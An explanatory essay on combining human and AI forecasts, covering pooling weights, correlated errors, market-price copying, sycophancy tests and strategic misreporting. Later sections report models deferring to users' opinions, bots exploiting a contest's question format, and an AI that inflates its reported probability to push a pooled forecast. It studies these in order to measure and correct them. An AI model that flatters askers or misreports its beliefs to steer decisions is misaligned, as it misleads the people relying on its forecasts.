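The combination weighted the two rankings equally, which can hide a real contribution, as the previous section showed, but probably didn't here. If one treats ranks as ordinary scores, a combined correlation of 0.67 implies that the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.58 with each other. A second ranking can then help only if its correlation with the outcome is above 0.74 × 0.58 = 0.43. The investor's was 0.45, only slightly above that, so the best weight on the investor would have been about 5%, and it would have raised the correlation from 0.74 by less than 0.001.

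The sample is small, and everyone worked from the same anonymous 500-word summaries, so the investors couldn't use what they knew about the founders or ask questions, as experts often can. The result also depends on the measure. The managers' top five projects raised 85% as much as the five that raised the most, while the best investor's top five raised 50% as much. But one project raised about 41% of the true top five's total, so much of the managers' success may have come from picking that one.

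In most older research on combining human and machine forecasts, the machines were the weaker side. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran a Hybrid Forecasting Competition before language models were useful forecasters. One entry, SAGE, combined human forecasts with those of statistical models, which extrapolate a series from its own past values. According to *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), SAGE beat its human-only baseline. People using another method, Human Forest, chose their own comparison classes, looked up base rates in historical databases, and beat the statistical models. Both results show that machines could help people forecast, but not that people improve a machine that is already as good as they are.

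*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Few of the experiments concerned forecasting. Combinations tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and lose when the AI was better. But in most of the experiments, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final choice. A person who overrules a better forecaster too often can do much more damage than a formula that gives that person's forecast a weight of 10%.

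*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes another arrangement, in which a person and a machine each answer yes or no without seeing the other's answer, and a second person decides if they disagree. Suppose the machine is right 80% of the time and everyone's errors are independent. The arrangement is more accurate than the machine alone if each person is right more than two thirds of the time. If each person is right 70% of the time, the arrangement is right 83% of the time and needs the second person in only 38% of cases. But the paper finds that if the errors are strongly correlated, a machine that is better than the people does best alone.

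### How much ten Pros could add to ten bots

Metaculus' FutureEval tournaments provide a stricter test, because the human Pro team is as good as any. If the Pro team's and the bot team's log scores on a question differ by δ, averaging their probabilities gives a log score at most δ² ÷ 8 above the average of their two scores. In spring 2026 the difference had a standard deviation of about 18.4 points per question, or 0.184 in natural logarithms, which limits the average gain from pooling to about 0.4 points.

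If the two teams are equally good, adding the Pros would raise the probability a bot forecast gives to what happens from 70% to 70.3%. If the Pros are really better by 1.25 points, their measured lead that season, it would rise to about 70.7%. The summer scores were noisier, so the gain for equal teams could be up to about 1.3 points, which would raise 70% to 70.9%.

The gain is small because each team's forecast already combined ten forecasts, which removes most individual error. Some of the Pros may also have consulted AI, which would make the teams' forecasts more similar. A lone analyst would disagree with the bots more often, but usually because the analyst was wrong. Even so, a small average gain can be worth paying for when the decision is important, and the gain may be concentrated in a few questions where the Pros knew something important.

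### Why correlated errors can mislead

Forecasters who always make the same mistakes add nothing to one another. Spiro (2026) concludes in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, amount to "a single oracle with noise". Spiro asked the three models to forecast 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. Their errors (forecast minus outcome) had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for members of human crowds.

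The correlation doesn't justify this conclusion, because errors measured this way all include the same outcome. The two forecasters from the earlier example each have a separate clue that is right 80% of the time, and each says 80% or 20%. They share no evidence, and each uses their own correctly. Each one's error averages −0.32 when the event happens and +0.32 when it doesn't, so the average product of their errors is 0.32² = 0.1024. Each one's average squared error is 0.16, so the correlation is 0.1024 ÷ 0.16 = 0.64.

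For any two calibrated forecasters with equal Brier scores and completely separate evidence,

correlation of errors = their Brier score ÷ the score from always giving the base rate.

Less accurate forecasters have more strongly correlated errors, even if they have nothing in common. Spiro's three models had an average Brier score of 0.175. If half of the questions resolved Yes, the formula gives a correlation of 0.70. If 35% did, it gives 0.77, which matches the measured value. The models weren't well calibrated, so this is only a rough benchmark, but it shows that a correlation of 0.77 is weak evidence of shared mistakes. The lower human correlation comes from earlier research on other questions, so it isn't a fair comparison.

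D is a better guide to what a pool can gain. Calculated from Spiro's Brier scores, average errors and correlations, it lies between 0.060 and 0.087 for the three pairs of models. This means the models typically differed by 25 to 29 percentage points, more than Bridgewater's AI differed from the market. Simply averaging the three models' forecasts would have scored about 0.150, better than the 0.161 scored by Claude, the best of the three. Leaks from training data don't explain the gain, because Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked when all three models were almost certain and right, and such questions reduce the measured disagreement.

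All three models gave events too high a probability, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) found a similar tendency towards Yes in 12 models. Averaging more models can't remove a bias that they all have. A human forecaster without that bias would help, but so would a formula with a constant term, such as full Platt scaling, which an organisation can use at no cost once it has enough resolved questions.

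### Another model instead of a person

An organisation can get a second opinion from a different AI. Aitchison and colleagues compared models' forecasts directly with each other, so shared outcomes didn't distort their measure of similarity. Grok 4 differed most from the others, which they gave as the reason it was the hardest to replace in their best team. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most about 0.6 points over the better of the two, on the scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Adding a model the researchers had fine-tuned for forecasting gained about 2.7 points. In the best mix of those three, the fine-tuned model had 56% of the weight. The researchers work at Mantic, which builds forecasting systems from such combinations.

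The gain from pooling can be large among weaker models. In one group that Peng and colleagues tested, the best single model scored 0.153 (lower is better), while a fitted pool of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QwQ-32B, each weaker alone, scored 0.137. Using different models also seems to help when models review one another's forecasts. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), three different models became more accurate after such a review, but copies of the same model did not.

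Variety without accuracy doesn't help, though. In FutureEval's summer 2026 season, a team of the ten best bots beat a team of all 274. An extra forecaster improves an average only if it adds more disagreement than error (by the ambiguity decomposition), and most of the other 264 bots evidently didn't.

By the same standard, an analyst has to add something that a second or third AI model would not, since the extra model costs far less. Some evidence suggests that people can do this because they vary more. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Abels and Lenaerts with groups of 2 to 16 members. Language models were more accurate individually, people were more diverse, and mixed groups did better than groups of only people or only models. An organisation can check this by pooling forecasts from several different AI models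 and testing whether adding the analyst's forecasts makes the combined forecast more accurate. Testing the analyst with only one model would give the analyst credit for variety that another model could supply.

### What happens as AI gets better

If AI systems and people both become more accurate, they should also agree more. If each is typically within 5 percentage points of the best possible forecast, they can't typically differ by more than 10 points, so D can't exceed 0.01. According to Vaticinus Research, Jeddi, Segovia-Martín and Servan-Schreiber (2026) found in *Crowdsourced versus Large Language Models Forecasting* that more accurate models already correlate more with the human consensus, and so add less to a mixed pool. They call this the accuracy–correlation effect. It can happen even if models don't copy people, because forecasts that separately get closer to the truth also get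 closer to each other.

If the AI and human forecasts are equally accurate, the best human weight stays at 50% however closely they agree. The gain from pooling is D ÷ 4, so it shrinks as the forecasts agree more. But when D is small, even a slight AI lead can make the human forecast worthless. The table assumes that the AI's Brier score is better by 0.005.

| Typical difference between the forecasts | D | Best human weight | Gain over the AI alone |
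|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.04 | 44% | 0.0077 |
| 14 points | 0.02 | 37.5% | 0.0028 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 25% | 0.0006 |
| 7 points | 0.005 | 0% | 0 |

On routine questions, human forecasts may stop being worth paying for before AI forecasts are clearly better. A gain of 0.0006 would take many thousands of questions to detect, and few organisations would pay a panel of analysts to get it. D could stay large on questions where people and the AI have different information, so an organisation should measure it separately for those.

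### What people may know that an AI doesn't

The surest thing human forecasters add is information that an AI system can't find. Suppose the manager asks whether a supplier will deliver on time, and the AI's forecast of 65% reflects all the public information. The analyst has heard that the supplier's chief engineer just resigned, which is three times as likely if the delivery will be late as if it will be on time. Dividing the AI's odds of 1.86 to 1 by three gives 0.62 to 1, or a 38% chance of on-time delivery. The analyst, who has also read the public reports, forecasts 40%.

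Averaging the human forecast of 40% with the AI's 65% gives 52%, which is much too high because the AI didn't know about the resignation. Telling the AI about the resignation and asking again, or updating its forecast by hand, would be better. So an organisation should ask its analysts for facts as well as probabilities, because a probability alone is less useful to a model. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* showed two models the median forecast of a crowd of 925 people on 31 questions. This improved the models' accuracy by 17% to 28%, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better.

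Human forecasters sometimes have private information that the AI lacks. A company may not want to share a confidential conversation with an outside AI provider, and local knowledge can be hard to write down. An analyst who has negotiated with a minister for years may recognise a bluff without being able to say how. In such cases, the analyst's probability may be the only way to pass on what they know, and it deserves more weight than their general record would suggest. The organisation still needs to score these forecasts separately, because people can be confident about inside knowledge that turns out to be worthless.

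It is less certain that human forecasts help with unusual events. *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a review of research on combining people and machines, concludes that human judgment remains critical in complex, uncertain or data-poor situations. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, takes the same view. A model plausibly has less to draw on when there are few past cases, but so do people. For example, human and AI forecasts both badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics in 2026, so averaging them would still have produced an underestimate.

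People may also make different kinds of errors from models, which would make their forecasts useful even without special knowledge, but the evidence for this is thin. Spiro compared the average errors of models and of the Metaculus community in five subject areas. For questions that resolved before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.87, and Spiro suggests that the models learned human biases from their training data. For later questions, the correlation was −0.28. But the comparison covers only five subject areas, the later period had only 60 questions, and both sides' errors are again calculated from the same outcomes. If technology questions happened to resolve No unusually often, people and models would both appear to overestimate technology.

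A better test would start with the resolved questions on which an organisation's AI pool was furthest from the outcome. The organisation could check whether its analysts had leaned towards the correct answer on those questions, then do the same for questions that the AI got right. Both sets matter because analysts who lean towards No on everything would look impressive on events that didn't happen. A weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the AI's can add more than a stronger one who makes the same errors as the AI. Analysts therefore have a reason to record their forecasts before they see the AI's, since once a forecast has moved towards the AI's, no one can tell whether the analyst would have made a different mistake.

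## Forecasts that copy or flatter someone else

Suppose the analyst sees the AI's 65% before answering and moves halfway towards it, from 40% to 52.5%. The manager doesn't know this and averages the two forecasts, getting about 59% instead of the 52.5% that the analyst's original 40% would have given. The AI has three quarters of the weight, although the manager meant to give it half. In general, if a person moves a share s of the way towards the AI and the organisation gives that person's forecast a weight of w, the person's own view has a weight of only w(1 − s).

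### How copying counts evidence twice

The error is larger under rules that treat agreement as extra evidence. Suppose an event starts at even odds, the AI's evidence justifies 80% (4 to 1) and the analyst's separate evidence justifies 60% (1.5 to 1). Together they justify 6 to 1, or 86%. An analyst who sees the AI's forecast first and updates on it perfectly will report 86%. An organisation that still treats the two forecasts as independent will multiply by the AI's odds again and get 24 to 1, or 96%.

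| What the analyst does | Odds the organisation calculates | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts without seeing the AI's number | 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Sees it and updates correctly | 4 × 6 = 24 to 1 | 96% |
| Sees it and repeats it | 4 × 4 = 16 to 1 | 94% |

In the middle row, the analyst has done nothing wrong. The analyst's 86% already includes the AI's evidence, so the organisation's best option is to use that figure and ignore the AI's forecast. Averaging the two counts the AI's evidence twice and gives 83%, which is too low.

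Copying also distorts the figures an organisation would use to set its weights. If the analyst always moves halfway, D, the mean squared disagreement, falls to a quarter of its true size, and the analyst seems to have little to add. An organisation that knows s can reverse the copying:

own forecast = (reported forecast − s × AI's forecast) ÷ (1 − s).

For the manager, (52.5 − 0.5 × 65) ÷ 0.5 recovers the analyst's 40%, but this works only if s is known and constant.

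### AI systems that follow the market

For market questions, ForecastBench shows the systems on its main leaderboard a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. In 2025 Bastani and colleagues found that several models copied it. GPT-4.5 submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices.

Most entrants would have done better to copy the market price more closely. In August 2026 Dominus tested the 527 entrants that had at least 50 resolved market questions. Of these, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price, and none reliably beat it after a correction for running 527 tests. Dominus describes this price as the one the entrants were shown, but the adjusted scores in the test use the price on the day the forecasts were due. That price was ten days newer and more accurate, with a mean Brier score of 0.077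 against 0.084. The older price is a fairer standard, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying it would have.

Without the correction, two entrants beat the newer price: Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Dominus defends leaving it out on the grounds that other people had singled out these two before the analysis. This defence is weaker for Cassi's system, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled it out for already having the top score.

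ForecastBench also runs its own models on the same questions with and without the market price. Without the price, their median score on the Brier Index was 51.5, barely above the 50 earned by always answering 50%. With it, their median was 68.1, but submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. So nearly all of these models' skill on market questions came from the price, and their changes to it made the forecasts worse overall. An organisation that pools such a model's forecast with the market price counts the same traders' judgments twice.

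An ordinary accuracy ranking won't show that a model is copying the market price. Vaticinus Research shows that subtracting the market's Brier score from every forecaster's doesn't help, because it subtracts the same amount from everyone on each question. The order stays the same, so a model that copies the price well still ranks highly.

However, a forecast can be close to the market price without being copied from it. One anonymous entrant was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of its forecasts, but half of all market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, where competent forecasters will often nearly agree. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

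Price copying also can't explain all of AI systems' results on ForecastBench. Half of the score comes from dataset questions, which have no crowd forecast to copy, and AI systems have caught up with the superforecasters on those too. Bastani and colleagues also found that models without access to market forecasts were improving by 0.036 Brier points a year on market questions, though from a low base. This is good evidence that AI systems can forecast. It is less useful to a manager with a question about a one-off event, because the Forecasting Research Institute itself considers market questions the better test of judgment about such events.

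A model can also use a crowd's number badly without copying it. The two models in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* did this when they revised their forecasts after seeing the human median. The prompt told them that crowds are hard to beat but sometimes wrong.

| Model | Brier score before seeing the crowd | After seeing it | Plain average of model and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
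| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The models moved further toward the crowd's forecast when they had started further from it, but simply averaging each model's initial forecast with the crowd's was significantly more accurate than either model's revised forecast. The test was small, and current models may do better.

### People who follow the AI

The largest experiment on forecasting with an AI assistant is *AI-Augmented Predictions*, in which 991 people answered six numerical questions in November 2023. One group could consult a version of GPT-4 told to reason like a superforecaster, and another could consult a version told to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts. When the researchers asked the two GPT-4 assistants the questions directly, the deliberately poor one did worse on all six. Its forecast of migrant arrivals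 across the Mediterranean was 471% too high, compared with 20% for the good one.

Yet both groups' errors were 24% to 28% smaller than the control group's, with no significant difference between the two. This odd result depends on one question about the Bitcoin network's computing power, which some people may have confused with the price of a bitcoin. The results make more sense without that question, though the researchers hadn't planned to drop it.

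| Assistant | Average person's error, five questions | Group's error, based on medians |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Good assistant | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Deliberately poor assistant | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The poor assistant made the average person more accurate but the group less accurate. This may be because it kept people from making wild guesses but pulled many of them towards the same wrong number, an error that taking the median can't correct. But with all six questions included, the group with the poor assistant had the lowest error, so the paper draws no firm conclusion about groups. The experiment also doesn't show how people would have done without AI, and Xu and colleagues point out that it doesn't isolate why the assistants helped.

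Spiro looked for AI influence on real forecasts in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. If forecasters had begun to follow AI, the community's forecasts should have moved towards language models' forecasts on those questions. They did (the correlation was 0.20), but they also moved towards the eventual outcome, as forecasts usually do when news arrives. After allowing for that, Spiro estimates that the community moved about 2% of the way towards the models' forecasts, with a 95% interval from −3% to 7%.

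The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It compares forecasts made before November 2022 with the first ones made after 1 February 2023, when few people had used ChatGPT for long. It also uses models released later to represent AI advice. It is therefore weak evidence about 2026, when top forecasters routinely use AI.

Newer experiments show that people revise their forecasts after seeing an AI's, but by very different amounts. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people who had made a forecast moved it, on average, 41% of the way towards advice from a "personal AI" and 44% of the way towards advice from a human expert, and their final forecasts were more accurate. When two AIs advised them, they kept about a third of the weight on their own first forecast. If an organisation then gave equal weight to the AI's forecast and the revised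 forecast of a person who had moved 41% of the way, that person's original forecast would get only about 30% of the total weight.

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), by contrast, people left their answers unchanged 79% of the time after seeing an AI's advice. The 377 participants judged from photographs whether someone was over 21. Their accuracy rose only from 62% to 66%, although the AI was right about 76% of the time. If people sometimes ignore an AI and sometimes move most of the way towards it, no single value of s will recover their own forecasts.

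### AI systems that agree with the asker

A sycophantic forecast moves further towards what the asker seems to believe or want than that belief justifies as evidence. Unlike deliberate misreporting, it doesn't require the model to have any aim.

The way developers train chatbots is a likely source of this flattery. People choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that the second model rates highly. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, cite evidence that both people and these rating models prefer answers that affirm the user. Training then rewards agreement even when the user is wrong. Forecasts are probably more exposed to this than most answers, because the rater doesn't know the outcome and a number close to their own guess is likely to seem sensible.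 Training on resolved questions with a proper score avoids this problem, because the score depends on the outcome instead of a rater's opinion.

Most measurements of sycophancy use questions with known answers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports a 2025 finding that simple statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong beliefs an average of 63.7% of the time across seven model families.

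But some of this may have little to do with pleasing the user. Shapira and colleagues gave four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic multiple-choice questions along with a wrong answer, and varied who had suggested it. An apparently reliable outside source changed the models' answers far more often than the user did, and the models followed a source more often when the prompt claimed it was more accurate. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source. It also made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer.

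Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is largely an error in weighing information, in which the model gives too much weight to the user's unsupported opinion. Training could still be a cause, since a habit learned from approval could persist when nobody is there to approve. The finding suggests that sycophancy and price copying have a common cause, because in both cases the model relies heavily on a number in its prompt. The models gave particular weight to answers from a lookup tool, which is how an AI forecasting system would usually get a market price.

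In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on probabilities. They asked models how a negotiation or debate would end, whether an action was moral and whether it was culturally acceptable. Each question had a neutral version, one in which a named person believed in the outcome, and one in which the user did. The table shows how the average shifts in log odds would change a forecast of 50%.

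| Model | After "someone else believes it" | After "I believe it" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 76% |

A rational forecaster might move somewhat in both cases, because an opinion can be evidence, but moving further for the user than for a stranger is suspicious. The difference was about two points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini and 27 points for the tiny Llama model. None of these is a leading model now, and only one of the three tasks was forecasting, so the table is more useful as an example of how to measure the effect than as an estimate of its current size.

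Atwell and colleagues also compared the models' answers with Bayes' rule. Suppose a model gives an outcome a 40% chance, and gives a piece of evidence a 60% chance of appearing if the outcome will happen and a 30% chance if it won't. Once the evidence appears, the forecast under Bayes' rule should be 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.18) = 57%. If the model's forecast is 62%, and rises to 70% when the user expects the outcome, the user's opinion has increased the error from 5 points to 13. But if the forecast is 48% and rises to 56%, the opinion has reduced the error from 9 points to 1.

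The user's opinion raised Claude Haiku 4.5's error by about 3 points where the model had already moved too far, and lowered it by about 9 where it hadn't moved far enough. Over all questions the error hardly changed, so a test of average accuracy alone could miss sycophancy. But this benchmark isn't quite right for forecasting, because it covers only the evidence in the question and gives the opinion no value, while an experienced analyst's opinion usually has some.

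### A test with paired prompts

An organisation can run a version of this test on its own AI system, with questions like those it normally asks.

1. Ask each question with no stated opinion, several times, and average the log odds.
2. Ask it again with a high opinion ("I think the chance is about 80%") and, in a separate conversation, with a low one ("about 20%"). Use the same search results each time, so that differences in what the system finds don't affect the comparison.
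3. Repeat this with askers of different expertise, and with the same opinion from a third party.
4. Measure the movement as the share of the gap between the two opinions that appears in the forecasts.
5. Subtract the share that the opinion deserves as evidence.

The movement is

movement = (log odds after the high opinion − log odds after the low one) ÷ (log odds of 80% − log odds of 20%).

The denominator is 2.77. A system that ignores opinions scores 0%, and one that repeats them scores 100%. The neutral forecast shows whether the system shifts equally in both directions or, for instance, only towards the opinions of optimistic users.

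To estimate how much weight the asker's opinion should get, the organisation needs past questions on which people like the asker forecast without seeing the AI's number. It can fit a weighted average of the person's and the AI's log odds to the outcomes, then use the person's weight from that fit. The table shows invented results for a question on which the neutral forecast is 60%.

| Source of the opinion | Forecast after "80%" | After "20%" | Movement | What the opinion is worth | Excess |
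|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asker with no expertise | 66% | 48% | 27% | 5% | 22 points |
| Third party with no expertise | 65% | 51% | 21% | 5% | 16 points |
| Asker who is a specialist | 70% | 41% | 44% | 35% | 9 points |

The system shifts its forecast most for the specialist, but most of that shift is justified. The largest unjustified shift, 22 points, is for the asker with no expertise. Of those 22 points, 16 also appear when the opinion comes from a third party, so only 6 are specific to the user.

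Varying the expertise matters because models respond strongly to labels. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told four models that nine others had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. When that answer was wrong, the models followed it 36.5% of the time on reading comprehension if the nine were experts, and 16% if they were other AI models. Friends had about as much influence as AI models. Every group was wrong half the time by design, but the models couldn't know that, and deferring to nine experts who agree is often sensible. These results therefore show that the models are sensitive to the label, but the last step of the test is needed to show whether they are too sensitive.

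An opinion's worth also depends on how much the AI already knows. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a source of the same reliability could help a model where the model's own competence was low and harm it where that competence was high. A rule based only on the source was not the best for any of the nine models tested. An organisation therefore has to re-estimate an opinion's worth when the model changes, and the old estimate will usually be too high if the new model is better.

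If the organisation will pool the asker's forecast with the AI's, the AI should not adjust its own forecast in response to the asker's. Even a rational adjustment would make the pooled forecast count the asker's evidence twice.

Steps 1 to 4 don't need outcomes, so the organisation can use questions that won't resolve for years, as long as there are enough of them to average out the differences between runs. If repeated runs of the same prompt vary by 0.5 in log odds (between about 38% and 62% for a forecast of 50%), about 100 questions, with one high and one low prompt each, give a standard error of 2.5 points for the average movement.

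### What the remedies cost

The surest remedy is to collect every forecast before anyone sees anyone else's. In a method called the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI answer separately, and a second person settles any disagreement. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on ten sets of yes-or-no judgments, from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. It was more accurate in all ten sets than letting a person see the AI's answer and then decide, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

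Separate answers did better than advice mainly because people who saw correct advice they disagreed with took it only 34% of the time, while the second person sided with a correct AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, separate answers did about 12 points worse than advice, so the benefit depends on the AI usually being right, as it was in 77% of cases. Separate answers also required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

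When the forecasts are probabilities, a formula can take the second person's place, and the main drawback is the time required. Discussion is worth keeping because forecasters in teams have done better than individuals. An organisation can store everyone's first forecast, let people exchange facts and reasons, and then store a second forecast. It should not extremize the second forecasts, because by then the forecasters share most of the evidence.

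Hiding the crowd's forecast, here a market price, from the AI makes the AI's forecast less accurate. For ForecastBench's own models, the loss was about 16 index points, and an organisation would do better to use the price and drop a model that weak. For Bridgewater's stronger system, the loss on ForecastBench market questions was 0.010 Brier points. The organisation can add the price back by pooling it with the AI's forecast, but if that system's forecasts differed from the price as much as they did in Bridgewater's larger test, a plain average would have recovered only about 0.006 of the 0.010. This suggests that a good system can already use a price about as well as a formula can. The reason to hide the price is that the organisation can then see what the AI contributes. However, hiding it is hard, because a system that searches the web can find the price, and blocking prediction-market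 sites won't remove the odds quoted in news stories.

An easier way to discourage the AI from copying or flattering the analyst is to word the question neutrally. The manager can ask whether the supplier will deliver by the agreed date without mentioning the analyst's 40% forecast or saying that the contract looks risky. Leaving out the analyst's views also leaves out what the analyst knows, so the prompt should still include facts, such as the chief engineer's resignation, without the conclusion the analyst drew from them.

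Telling the model not to be sycophantic is a poor substitute. When Shapira and colleagues tried such instructions, models followed both users and reliable sources less, and the two drops had a correlation of 0.87. Differences between models show the same trade-off. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a credible source gave the answer, the rates were 27% and 98%. The suggested answer was correct on half of these questions.

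Retraining can also make a model follow people other than the user. Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned the small Llama model on its own most Bayesian answers, which cut the extra shift toward a user's opinion, compared with a third party's, from 1.16 to 0.12 in log odds. But the model began to follow third parties, which it had previously ignored, and its total shift after a user's opinion fell by only a third. An organisation that tests a supposedly less sycophantic model should check that it still changes its forecast when the prompt contains good evidence.

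## When a forecaster gains by not reporting its belief

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster that cares only about its expected score does best by reporting its belief. Many forecasters also care about something else, such as a prize, their influence on a decision, or the event itself. A forecast is strategic if it departs from the forecaster's belief to serve such a goal. Leaderboards, pooled forecasts and choices between actions each create a different reason to misreport.

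### Prizes for coming first

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a forecaster is more likely to win a prize if it exaggerates. Two forecasters put the chance of an event at 80% and 90%, and the one with the better Brier score wins. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it thinks has a 20% chance. If it reports 95% instead, it wins if the event happens, which it thinks has an 80% chance. The exaggeration worsens its expected Brier score by 0.15² = 0.0225, but the prize depends only on which forecaster scores better.

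In 2007 Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed a contest between two forecasters who each cared partly about a proper score and partly about beating the other. According to Witkowski and colleagues' summary of the result, such forecasters typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe. Some real contestants also choose their entries to beat their rivals. Andrew Landgraf, who built the winning model in a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, told the host site Kaggle that the method modelled both the games and the other contestants' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish.

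Forecasters are most tempted to misreport their beliefs when a contest has few questions. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that each of 50 independent events has a 70% chance, but reports 80%. The exaggerated forecast scores better than the honest one if more than three quarters of the events happen, and the chance of that is 22%. With 340 questions, it falls to about 2%. The Metaculus Cup has only 50 or 60 questions and hundreds of entrants. An honest entrant of average skill has well under a 1% chance of winning, so a gamble that succeeds 22% of the time may look attractive.

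Lichtendahl and colleagues found in 2013 that, under one model of how forecasters share information, a plain average of exaggerated forecasts was more accurate than a plain average of honest ones. Plain averages of honest forecasts tend to be too cautious, and exaggeration can offset this. But an organisation that already extremizes would correct for the same caution twice, and it can't know how much each contestant exaggerated.

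Witkowski and colleagues repair the incentive by turning the prize into a lottery. Let each forecaster's score be 1 minus the Brier score on the question. With n forecasters,

chance of winning = (1 + own score − average score of the others) ÷ n.

These chances always add up to 1. A forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so it maximises its chance of winning by maximising its own expected score. Because the score is proper, it does this by reporting its true belief. In the example, the forecaster who believes 80% expects a 50.5% chance of the prize if it reports 80% and a 49.4% chance if it reports 95%.

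The drawback is that the winner of the prize is decided largely by luck. Even a perfect forecaster competing against people who are always certain and wrong has only a 2 ÷ n chance of winning, where n is the number of forecasters. With 173 forecasters, the number of bots in FutureEval's spring season, that is 1.2%. Averaging the chances over many questions doesn't raise this limit.

A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows. But the number needed can be very large. If one forecaster reports the true chance of 70% and another reports 60%, their Brier scores differ by 0.01 on average. Comparing total scores picks the better forecaster 95% of the time after about 230 questions, while the lottery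 version needs about 27,000. The lottery version also guarantees that honest reporting is the best strategy only if the answer to one question tells forecasters nothing about the others, which is often untrue when several questions concern the same war or economy.

Witkowski and colleagues proved that a contest needs some randomness to always make honesty strictly better than every alternative. Contests that need one winner therefore have to choose between honest forecasts and a reliable winner. An organisation with its own analysts and AI systems usually doesn't need a winner, so it can pay or rate each forecaster by that forecaster's own score.

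### Spiked distributions

A contestant can also gain from the way a contest measures a forecast, even if the scoring rule is proper. This happened in FutureEval's spring 2026 season, when some questions asked for a whole number, such as how many commercial aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, but Metaculus had set them up as if any decimal were possible. For such questions the log score rewards the probability density at the outcome, so some bot makers put all their probability on whole numbers. This produced a spiky graph that Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution".

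If the spikes fill a fifth of the range, the density at each whole number is five times as high as in a smooth forecast with the same shape. The log score rises by ln 5, or about 1.6, although the bot knows no more about aircraft deliveries. People couldn't easily do the same because they had to draw their distributions by hand on a screen. Metaculus responded by converting the affected questions it found so that each whole number has its own probability.

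Strictly speaking, the spiked forecasts were honest, because anyone who knows that Airbus can't deliver 60.4 aircraft believes that answer has zero chance. The question format was flawed because it rewarded attention to the software as though it were forecasting skill. An organisation that compares an AI system with its analysts should therefore check that both can express the same forecasts.

### Influence on the pool

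A forecaster that cares about the pooled answer has a reason to exaggerate even without a contest. In an equally weighted linear pool with a human forecast of 50%, an AI that aims for an answer of 70% should report 90%. In general, if the human has weight w,

report = (target − w × human's forecast) ÷ (1 − w).

A forecaster can misreport its belief with the innocent aim of making the pooled forecast accurate. Suppose the manager's AI has only this aim, believes that the chance is 65%, and does not revise that belief in light of the analyst's 40%. It would report 90%, because the average of 40% and 90% is 65%. If the analyst reasons the same way and aims for 40%, each will counter the other's exaggeration until the AI reports 100% and the analyst 0%. The manager then gets 50%, and would get the same answer from any two such forecasters with beliefs on opposite sides of 50%.

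How far one forecaster can move the combined forecast depends on the pooling method. If a human says 50%, an AI with half the weight in a linear pool can move the result only between 25% and 75%. With the same weight in a log-odds pool that limits forecasts to between 1% and 99%, it can move the result anywhere between 9% and 91%. A median of three or more forecasts is harder to manipulate. If two analysts say 50% and 55% and the AI believes 70%, the median is 55%, and the AI can't raise it by reporting 99%.

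Scoring the AI on its own forecast discourages large exaggerations but barely penalizes small ones, because the expected penalty for misreporting grows with the square of the distance between the report and the AI's belief. Suppose the pool gives the AI's forecast half the weight, and raising the pooled answer by one percentage point is worth as much to the AI as a 0.004 improvement in its Brier score. Its best report is then 10 points above its belief. This exaggeration worsens its expected Brier score by 0.01 but raises the pooled answer by five points, which is worth 0.02 to the AI. A proper score therefore reduces exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it when the AI has a stake in the pooled answer.

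### Weights that depend on past scores

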